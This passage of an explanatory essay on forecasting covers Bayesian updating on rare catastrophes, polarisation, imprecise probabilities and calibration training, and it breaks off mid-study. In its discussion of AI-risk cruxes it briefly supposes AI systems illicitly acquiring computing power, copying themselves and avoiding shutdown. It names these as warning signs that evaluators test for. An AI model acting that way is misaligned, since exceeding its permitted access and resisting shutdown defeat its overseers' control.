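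Convergence was much slower for rare events. When QuantEcon drew the coin's rate at random from the first person's prior, the average d was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. Convergence was slowest when heads came up less than 0.4% of the time. Few people worried about a catastrophe expect to get 2,000 observations of anything similar.

### A slow case: 0.1% or 1% a year

Suppose two people agree that a disaster has a fixed chance of happening each year, either 0.1% or 1%. The optimist gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and the pessimist gives the same odds in favour of the higher one.

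A year without the disaster has a probability of 99.9% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. It therefore favours the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years needed to shift the odds tenfold is

ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254

| Quiet years | Combined likelihood ratio for the lower rate | Optimist's probability for the 1% rate | Pessimist's probability for the 1% rate |
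|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.1% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 8.4% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.9% | 80% |
| 254 | 10 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 508 | 99 | 0.1% | 9% |

At the start, the pessimist puts the overall chance of a disaster in the next year at 0.92%, and the optimist puts it at 0.18%. After 254 years without a disaster, their estimates are 0.55% and 0.11%, so the pessimist's is still five times as high.

The disaster itself would be much stronger evidence. It is ten times as probable in any given year at the higher rate, so one disaster would offset the evidence from 254 years without one. But if the higher rate is correct, there is a 92% chance that the disaster happens within 254 years, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

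Quiet years can also provide no evidence about whether a volcano will explode. Suppose one geologist thinks it will explode once the pressure inside reaches a certain level, and another thinks it will vent harmlessly at that point. Both expect nothing to happen before then. Each quiet year below that level therefore has a probability of 100% on either view and a likelihood ratio of 1, and the combined ratio for a thousand such years is still 1.

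### How the same evidence can push people apart

So far, the evidence has moved both people in the same direction. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, gives an example in which two people, here called Lena and Hugo, react to the same evidence in opposite ways without either making a mistake. They are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. Then they learn that the best policies are either liberal on both issues or conservative on both, but nothing they learn favours one of these over the other.

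| Best policies | Lena before | Lena after | Hugo before | Hugo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Liberal on the economy only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Liberal on immigration only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Conservative on both | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

Lena's probability that a liberal economic policy is best rises from 62.5% to 75%, while Hugo's falls from 37.5% to 25%. Their probabilities on immigration move apart by the same amount.

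Lena and Hugo agree about how probable the evidence is in each row of the table, but whether the evidence supports a liberal economic policy depends on what they think about immigration. For Lena, the evidence is 1.8 times as probable if the liberal economic policy is best as it is if the conservative one is, and for Hugo the reverse is true. Nielsen and Stewart show that, in general, evidence moves two people further apart on a claim when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who gives the claim the lower probability and above 1 for the other.

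People who agree on a question can come to disagree sharply after seeing the same evidence. In an example Nielsen and Stewart use, two people give a claim probabilities of 10% and 90%. Someone then tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the claim. Before seeing how it landed, both give a 50% chance to "either the claim is true and the coin landed heads, or the claim is false and it landed tails". If they see heads, their probabilities for this statement become 10% and 90%, because it is now true only if the claim is true, and they already disagreed about the claim.

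Further evidence would bring Lena and Hugo back into agreement if it could distinguish "liberal on both" from "conservative on both". If no evidence ever does, they will continue to disagree. Danenberg also describes work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, who showed that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave people in substantial disagreement after an infinite amount of data.

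These examples show the risk of diagnosing bias too quickly. In a 1979 experiment, psychologists showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies on whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Coherent people can respond this way, so the result doesn't prove that the participants were irrational, as many people thought. But the theory doesn't show that they were coherent either.

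### Do unprecedented catastrophes have a stable probability?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, argues that evidence can't bring opinions about unprecedented catastrophes together. It calls a probability "canonical" if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. By this standard, an asteroid impact big enough to cause extinction has a canonical probability even though nobody has seen one, because astronomers can measure orbits and any reasonable model will give a similar answer from those measurements.

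The argument about catastrophes like extinction from AI goes roughly like this:

1. A framework plays the role of the programming language in a simplicity prior, so it determines which hypotheses count as short.
2. Two reasonable frameworks can favour opposite hypotheses. The essay contrasts Yudkowsky, for whom disaster is the simple default, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.
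3. Hypotheses that predict disaster and hypotheses that predict safety fit the history so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. The essay calls this "evidential screening".
4. The posterior therefore depends almost entirely on the framework.

For example, suppose one family of models gives a catastrophe a 90% chance and another gives it 1%. Framework A makes the first family 10 bits shorter, which is worth a factor of 1,024 in the odds, and framework B does the same for the second family. This is how much evidence for the safer family would change the overall probability:

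| Likelihood ratio for the safer family | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 45.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 1.0% |

With weak evidence, each framework returns the answer it started with, and averaging over both families of models doesn't help. The essay derives this correctly, but it assumes that the evidence is weak, and the last row shows that the result depends on that assumption. The mathematical appendix introduces screening as a definition, and the main theorem applies only if screening holds. The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't wash out the priors follows only if both sides expected those years to be safe. If one side had expected a disaster within twenty years, it would have been wrong.

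The second step is also an assumption. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter a prior, but it doesn't show that any two real frameworks come close to that limit. Nobody has written Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's views as programs and compared their lengths. The essay notes that Bostrom's paper considers probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending any one of them.

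The essay has a separate argument about evidence that isn't neutral. If an AI system finds many security flaws in software, one side may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while the other may expect the scare to lead to better regulation. This is the same pattern as with Lena and Hugo. The essay treats the gap between the two sides as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap by one step. If 40% of observations widen it, a gap of ten steps takes 50 observations to close on average. If 49% do, it takes 500, and if more than half do, the gap tends to grow forever. The essay doesn't estimate the actual percentage.

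Its last argument is about defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people do. No finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, so any rule that classifies futures after a finite time will misclassify some possible futures. This is a problem for that definition, but not for a claim like "humans will be extinct by 2100", which the state of the world in 2100 would settle.

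### Near misses and early signs

Near misses can provide evidence about an event that has never happened. The Moon's distance is about 60 times the Earth's radius, so a circle reaching to the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. For every 3,600 asteroids that pass closer than the Moon, roughly one should hit us, or slightly more because gravity pulls them in. Astronomers can therefore estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by counting the ones that pass nearby.

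Near misses can also speed up convergence in the slow case above. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree that one dangerous incident in ten turns into a disaster. The 0.1% rate then implies a 1% chance of an incident each year, and the 1% rate implies a 10% chance. A year without any incident favours the lower rate by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so a tenfold shift in the odds takes 24 years instead of 254. Each incident that ends harmlessly favours the higher rate by 10 to 1.

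But they may disagree about what a near miss means. The pessimist could think incidents happen once a decade and one in ten becomes a disaster, while the optimist thinks they happen just as often but safeguards stop 99 in 100. They then predict the same number of incidents. Each harmless one favours the optimist by only 1.1 to 1, and incidents are a decade apart, so a tenfold shift in the odds again takes about 240 years.

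Evidence about how a disaster would happen can help in the same way. If a claim depends on several steps, people can test the early ones without waiting for the last. The LessWrong essay accepts this and recommends looking for signs that both sides agree on in advance, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power, or a new virus starting to spread steadily between people. It adds that both sides must also agree beforehand which way the sign would move their probabilities. This is good advice, and it means that screening isn't inevitable for unprecedented events. Whether screening occurs for a given claim depends on whether anyone can find such signs.

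### An attempt to find evidence that both sides would accept

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for signs like these for AI. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about threats to humanity.

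The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts on relevant subjects. All the concerned participants were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested them.

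For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years.

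| Median probability of catastrophe | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Even this small change wasn't all due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their probabilities said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

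Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

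The participants did expect some evidence to matter. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's examples of a question this informative has a 20% chance of a reassuring answer that would lower a concerned person's probability from 25% to 6.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 5. Another has a 20% chance of a worrying answer that would raise a sceptic's from 1% to 3.4%, a ratio of about 3.5. Both are well above the ratio of about 1 that the LessWrong essay assumes, but they rest on people's predictions of their own reactions.

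But much of this evidence would move only one side. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects in the next few years or from progress in most of its abilities. Both would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

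Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery. Evidence from before 2030 can do little to settle what will happen after 2100.

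The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought about what happened to large animals when humans arrived, a comparison that also produced the highest priors in Freitas-Groff's survey. Eight weeks of argument didn't change which comparison either group found more natural.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly, and their forecasts date from 2023, when AI systems were much less capable. It is better evidence about the effect of discussion than about the effect of new data, since little new information arrived in eight weeks. Most of the questions should be answered by 2030, when researchers can check whether the participants change their minds as much as they predicted.

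## Should a claim without a reference class get a number, a range or neither?

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still disagreed widely about AI after eight weeks of argument. Some people conclude from disagreements like this that nobody should put numbers on such claims. Others think a single number is still the clearest way to state an opinion, and a third group would use a range.

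### The case for one number

People have to act on uncertain claims whether or not they put numbers on them, and their choices limit what their probabilities can be. Someone who cares only about money and refuses to pay $2 to prevent a possible $100 loss is acting as if the chance of loss is 2% or less. If they pay $5 for the same protection a week later, having learned nothing new, the two choices are inconsistent. They would be more likely to notice this if they had written down a number.

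Words can also hide disagreements. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant that the odds were favourable.

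The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda Galaxy, but the first is much easier to imagine. Percentages make such differences easy to express. He also says a number doesn't have to show how much someone knows. You would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and you would give the same chance to a coin you suspect is biased if you didn't know which way. Anyone who wants to know what an estimate is based on can ask.

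Alexander adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is the weakest part of his case because, as with life around Sirius, a different list of possibilities would give a different number. But he doesn't think anyone knows that little. We know, for instance, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

### How much accuracy does rounding cost?

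Critics of numerical forecasts often complain about false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, other than how strongly the analyst feels.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bins, for example, forecasts of 5% and 30% both become 17%. This is how much worse the scores became on the median question:

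| Forecasters | Seven bins (official US intelligence wording) | Three bins (like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence) | Two bins (like "likely" and "unlikely") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 55% | 142% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their scores were very low to begin with. If someone gives 3% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 17% raises the error to 0.029, about thirty times as much. But the researchers found that the losses didn't depend on extreme forecasts or on questions that were about to close.

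This is strong evidence against saying only "likely" or "unlikely". The evidence for exact percentages is weaker, because seven well-chosen categories lose less than 2% on a typical question. Seven may still be too few for rare events. The lowest official bin covers everything up to 5%, so 0.1% and 4% become the same forecast. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Friedman, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

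The study could use only questions whose answers later became known, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. Nobody can calculate how much accuracy we lose by rounding a probability for life around Sirius, because there is no known outcome to score it against. The results answer critics who thought world politics too complex for fine distinctions, but they don't show that someone who says 3% about a hard-to-test claim knows anything that someone who says 5% doesn't.

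### A range of probabilities

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses an example to explain why a single number can seem unreasonable. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we are asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The evidence gives even a perfect reasoner no obvious reason to prefer 54% to 18%, so more computing power wouldn't help.

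The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley think that evidence like this calls for an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 80%, instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a single coherent prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person holds a definite opinion only where all the members agree. Someone with this range would pay up to $10 for a bet that returns $100 if the next object is toothpaste and sell it for $80 or more, but they needn't do either at prices in between.

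Ranges can distinguish a fair coin from a coin about which we know nothing. The fair coin's chance of heads is exactly 50%, while the unknown coin's range runs from 0% to 100%. Defenders of single numbers reply that they can also distinguish the two coins, by how much new evidence would change each estimate. With a uniform prior over the unknown coin's chance of heads, seeing one head raises the estimate for that coin from 50% to 67%, while the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%.

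Giving each outcome a single probability doesn't by itself explain why many people prefer bets whose chances they know. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised an example with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. If people use ranges of probabilities instead, they can reasonably prefer the bets whose chances they know. But they may suspect that whoever is offering the bets has rigged the urn, which can explain the same choices without ranges.

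### Evidence that widens the range

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle in which people who use a range seem to respond absurdly to evidence. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your range is 0% to 100%. Someone who knows the answer writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other word on the tails side. They paint over the coin's markings so that you can see the words but can't tell which side is heads, and then toss it.

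1. Before you see the result, your probability of heads is 50%.
2. Suppose the coin shows "true". It landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads must now equal your probability for the claim. That is anything from 0% to 100%.
3. Suppose it shows "false" instead. Now it landed heads only if the claim is false, and your range is again 0% to 100%.

Philosophers call this widening "dilation". White objects that if you know your range for heads will be 0% to 100% whichever word you see, you should have that range already. But everyone agrees that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads before the toss.

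Defenders of ranges reply that the word is relevant evidence. On seeing "true", someone who is 90% sure of the claim should become 90% sure of heads, and someone who is 10% sure of the claim should drop to 10%. Only a person at exactly 50% should ignore the word. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where two people agree about a statement involving a coin, then disagree sharply once they see how it landed. Neither made a mistake, and the committee contains both of them. The range looks the same after either result, but a member who moves up on seeing "true" would have moved down on seeing "false".

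Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so the puzzle isn't only a problem for ranges. The replies seem to answer the charge of irrationality, but dilation still has a practical drawback, which comes up again with Elga's bets.

### A range that never narrows

Suppose you start with a range of 0% to 100% for a coin landing heads, and then see 500 heads and 500 tails. You should surely now think the coin is close to fair. But if the range covers every possible prior, some of those priors will barely change. One is equivalent to having already seen a million tosses, 99% of them heads, and it still gives heads 98.95%. Others are just as hard to shift from other numbers, so the range remains 0% to 100%, a problem called belief inertia.

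Joyce accepts this result. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how its past tosses should change their opinion. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, replies that the problem affects far more than strange coins. Joyce wants the committee to include every prior that the evidence permits. Before any evidence comes in, that means including priors that assign nearly every number to nearly every claim. Vallinder argues that people who followed this rule would be stuck at 0% to 100% on every claim that their evidence didn't logically prove or refute.

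Excluding extreme starting points doesn't help. Vallinder proved that a committee whose estimates start between 10% and 90% will still cover that whole range after any number of tosses, as long as there is no limit on how stubborn its members can be. A limit on stubbornness does help. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes priors for which

new estimate = (weight × starting estimate + heads seen) / (weight + tosses seen)

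A prior's weight is the number of earlier tosses it counts as. If every prior in the set has a weight of 10, the range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is 49.5% to 50.5%. If every weight is 1,000, the range is 25% to 75%.

Bradley thinks that inertia is the right result for complete ignorance, but that people are almost never completely ignorant. This is sensible, though the evidence doesn't determine whether the weight should be 10 or 1,000. Someone who uses a range therefore still has to choose a prior, but can choose a less specific one. For a yes-or-no claim, a moderate range avoids inertia, because strong enough evidence moves every number in it close to 0% or 100%.

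### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that nobody can act sensibly on a range. He imagines offering someone two bets on rain, one after the other. The person knows that both are coming, will learn nothing about the weather between the bets, and cares only about money.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Suppose a person's range for the probability of rain is 10% to 80%. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Bet A gains $12.50 on average if the probability of rain is 10% and loses $5 if it is 80%. Bet B also gains at some probabilities in the range and loses at others. If the person may refuse any bet like this, they may refuse both and give up the certain $5 they would get by taking both. Someone with a single probability would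 never refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking below 60% and Bet B is worth taking above 40%.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. But then they would have exact betting prices, which the range was supposed to avoid. They could become more confident of rain after refusing Bet A, but their refusal is no evidence about the weather. Or they could plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not they refused Bet A, so the refusal shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money.

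In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the option whose average payoff is highest according to its least favourable committee member. Someone who follows this rule takes both bets, because they can work out what they will later do about Bet B. If they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B as well and end up with nothing. If they take Bet A, they will also take Bet B, because a certain $5 is better than the risk of holding Bet A alone.

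This rule can require people to pay to avoid information. Suppose you are offered a bet on White's coin that wins you $20 if it landed heads and loses you $10 if it landed tails. Before you see the word, the bet is worth $5 on average. After you see it, some committee members are sure you will lose $10, so you refuse the bet. If you know this in advance, you would pay up to $5 not to look.

Other philosophers don't think Elga's argument succeeds even without that rule. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who can't rank two very different goods face similar problems, and that this doesn't show they must be able to rank them. Elga's bets are a good reason to consider related decisions together, but they give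 fairly weak support for inventing an exact probability in his toothpaste example.

### Declining to give a number

A range of 10% to 80% is still a claim about probability, and some people think that even a range would be misleading for certain purposes. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about human extinction caused by AI, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It goes roughly like this:

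1. A government that imposes costly restrictions has to justify them to the public. It shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability by using past cases, a theory or personal judgment.
3. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction from AI to supply a probability.
4. No theory supplies one either. Physics helps astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and governance.
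5. That leaves judgment. Forecasters' judgments differ enormously, and nobody can use their records on ordinary questions to show who is right about extinction.
6. These probabilities therefore can't justify costly public policies, such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the third premise is a matter of degree. Freitas-Groff found comparisons, but they gave such different priors that they support the premise more than they refute it. For the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph.

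They also calculate that records are a very poor way to identify people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never says less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better Brier score. Comparing them on the same questions would take far fewer, but still tens of thousands.

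Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they largely agree with Alexander on this. They are happy for companies and other private decision-makers to use extinction forecasts. For governments, they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

One reply is that officials who avoid numbers still make estimates. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, but one that is harder to check or compare with other people's. Numbers can also show changes of opinion that words hide. An official might call a risk "low" both before and after a serious incident, even if their probability rose from 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold increase is a good reason to ask what they learned and what else would change their mind.

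Readers of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. One reader said that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Another pointed out that preparing for one possibility often means being less prepared for another, so any policy reflects a judgment about which is more likely.

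Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is reasonable when the restriction would do significant harm, and they are right that a number alone can't meet that burden. But a government that does nothing also exposes people to a risk, and it has to judge how large that risk is. The readers' objection is therefore strongest where doing nothing could also do great harm.

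Alexander mainly defends numbers as a way to tell other people what someone thinks. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Both reports suggest that someone knowledgeable has arguments worth reading, though neither report is itself an argument. The comparison is a little generous, because climatologists largely agree with each other and AI experts don't.

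A private donor can act on a personal probability of 3% without convincing anyone else. If the donor publishes the 3%, readers will want to know what it is based on and how easily it might change. A government that wants to ban something needs reasons that people with different priors can assess, and neither "our experts say 3%" nor "our experts say 0.1% to 10%" is enough.

### When does a range settle what to do?

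Suppose a company has built a new kind of power plant, and its engineers put the chance of a serious failure somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. A failure would cost $100 million, the company cares only about money, and a repair would remove the risk completely. The repair is worth buying if

probability of failure > cost of repair / cost of failure

If the repair costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.05%. The whole range is above it, so the company should buy the repair, and the engineers have no practical reason to argue about the exact probability. If the repair costs $20 million, the threshold is 20%, and they can all agree not to buy it.

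If the repair costs $2 million, the threshold is 2%, which is inside the range. The repair costs far more than the expected loss of $100,000 at 0.1%, but far less than the expected loss of $10 million at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates works well for the $50,000 repair, but it doesn't help here.

A company that always prepares for the worst probability in its range will buy the $2 million repair. But this lets whoever proposed the 10% decide, and someone could change the decision by arguing for a slightly wider or narrower range.

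A test, if one exists, is a better option, because it could let the engineers agree on what to do even if they still disagree about the probability. Suppose a good result is ten times as probable if the plant is sound as if it is going to fail. A good result would lower the range to between 0.01% and 1.1%, and everyone could agree not to buy the repair. A bad result with a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of failure would raise the range to between 2.9% and 77%, and everyone could agree to buy it. If there is no such test, the company has to pick a number or a rule for acting without a number, and a government in the same position would have to defend its choice to people who would have chosen differently.

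## Does calibration training make stated probabilities more accurate?

Psychologists have tested since the 1950s whether a few hours of training improves the probabilities people state, and companies now sell courses based on the psychologists' methods. The training uses questions with known answers, so researchers can score people before and after.

### A typical session

The trainee answers a list of quiz questions and says how confident they are in each answer. Some questions are true/false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", and the trainee gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. For others, the answer is a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and the trainee gives a range they are 90% sure contains it. They then get feedback and try another list.

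Outcome feedback gives trainees the correct answers and a total score, while performance feedback compares their confidence with how often they were right. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about *efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, someone who spends a few hours training with performance feedback may find that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. They can then say 65% the next time they have that feeling.

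Testing whether training improves calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated person who assigns 80% probability to each of 20 answers has about a 9% chance of getting 13 or fewer (65%) right. With 200 answers, a score of 65% is almost certainly not bad luck.

One commercial course, from the company Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours and includes six tests with 200 questions in total. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe the procedure that it teaches for each question:

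1. Choose an answer or a range. Ranges should start out extremely wide.
2. Check the stated confidence with the equivalent bet test, which compares a bet on the answer with a bet on a wheel.
3. Assume the answer is wrong and think of reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a premortem.
4. Adjust for the errors that earlier tests revealed.

### Which part of the Brier score can training change?

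The rain forecasts near the start showed how the Brier score splits into parts. For any set of claims, with b as the share that turned out true:

Brier score = outcome uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b), which training can't change. The other two parts are the squared distances described in the rain example, averaged over all the claims.

Suppose Nora assigns a probability of 90% to each of 100 claims, of which 75 are true, and 30% to each of another 100, of which 35 are true. After seeing these results, she could say 75% and 35% instead. Or she could study the subject until she sorts the claims better, so that 90 in the first group and 20 in the second are true, and say 90% and 20%.

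| | Outcome uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2475 | 0.0400 | 0.0125 | 0.2200 |
| After correcting her numbers | 0.2475 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2075 |
| After learning to sort the claims better | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.1250 |

Correcting the numbers removes all the miscalibration but leaves the resolution unchanged, because the claims stay in the same groups. Nora can improve further only by learning something about the claims.

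Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* (2023) that forecasters can always make their miscalibration as small as they like, so good calibration alone isn't a sign of expertise. They recommend judging forecasters by the whole Brier score.

Feedback about resolution doesn't seem to help much. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. People who got feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, but those who got feedback on their resolution didn't improve on any measure, probably because knowing that you're bad at distinguishing likely wins from unlikely ones doesn't tell you which team will win.

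### One round of feedback does most of the work

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known training experiments. In one, people made 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they saw a graph of their calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

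The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

It was less clear what the participants had learned. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 new test questions to 15 of the trained people, three to twelve months after their training. Some of these people had seen the questions before, but not the answers. Most of the questions asked which of two places had more people. Twelve untrained people took the same test, as did eight researchers who had studied overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

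| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| How many of those were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Response to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people were the best calibrated, and they were much more careful about claiming certainty. All eight researchers were underconfident. They knew that people are usually overconfident and seem to have overcorrected.

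The last row shows the rise in people's confidence from hard questions to easy ones, divided by the rise in their accuracy. People got about 58% of the hard questions right and 81% of the easy ones, so their confidence should have been about 23 points higher on the easy ones. With a ratio of 0.30, it would rise by only about 7 points. Because their confidence rose too little, people tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard–easy effect. Trained people were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

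Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 78% right. For trained people, the estimate was 63%, close to the 67% they actually got right. The trained group may therefore have been "just lucky" with the difficulty of the test, and might have been worse calibrated than untrained people on a much easier one.

### Learning about the subject can increase overconfidence

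Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared performance feedback with teaching people about the subject. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to date and half easy. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Some students then got feedback on their calibration, some heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone judged 100 new slides. These are the results before and after:

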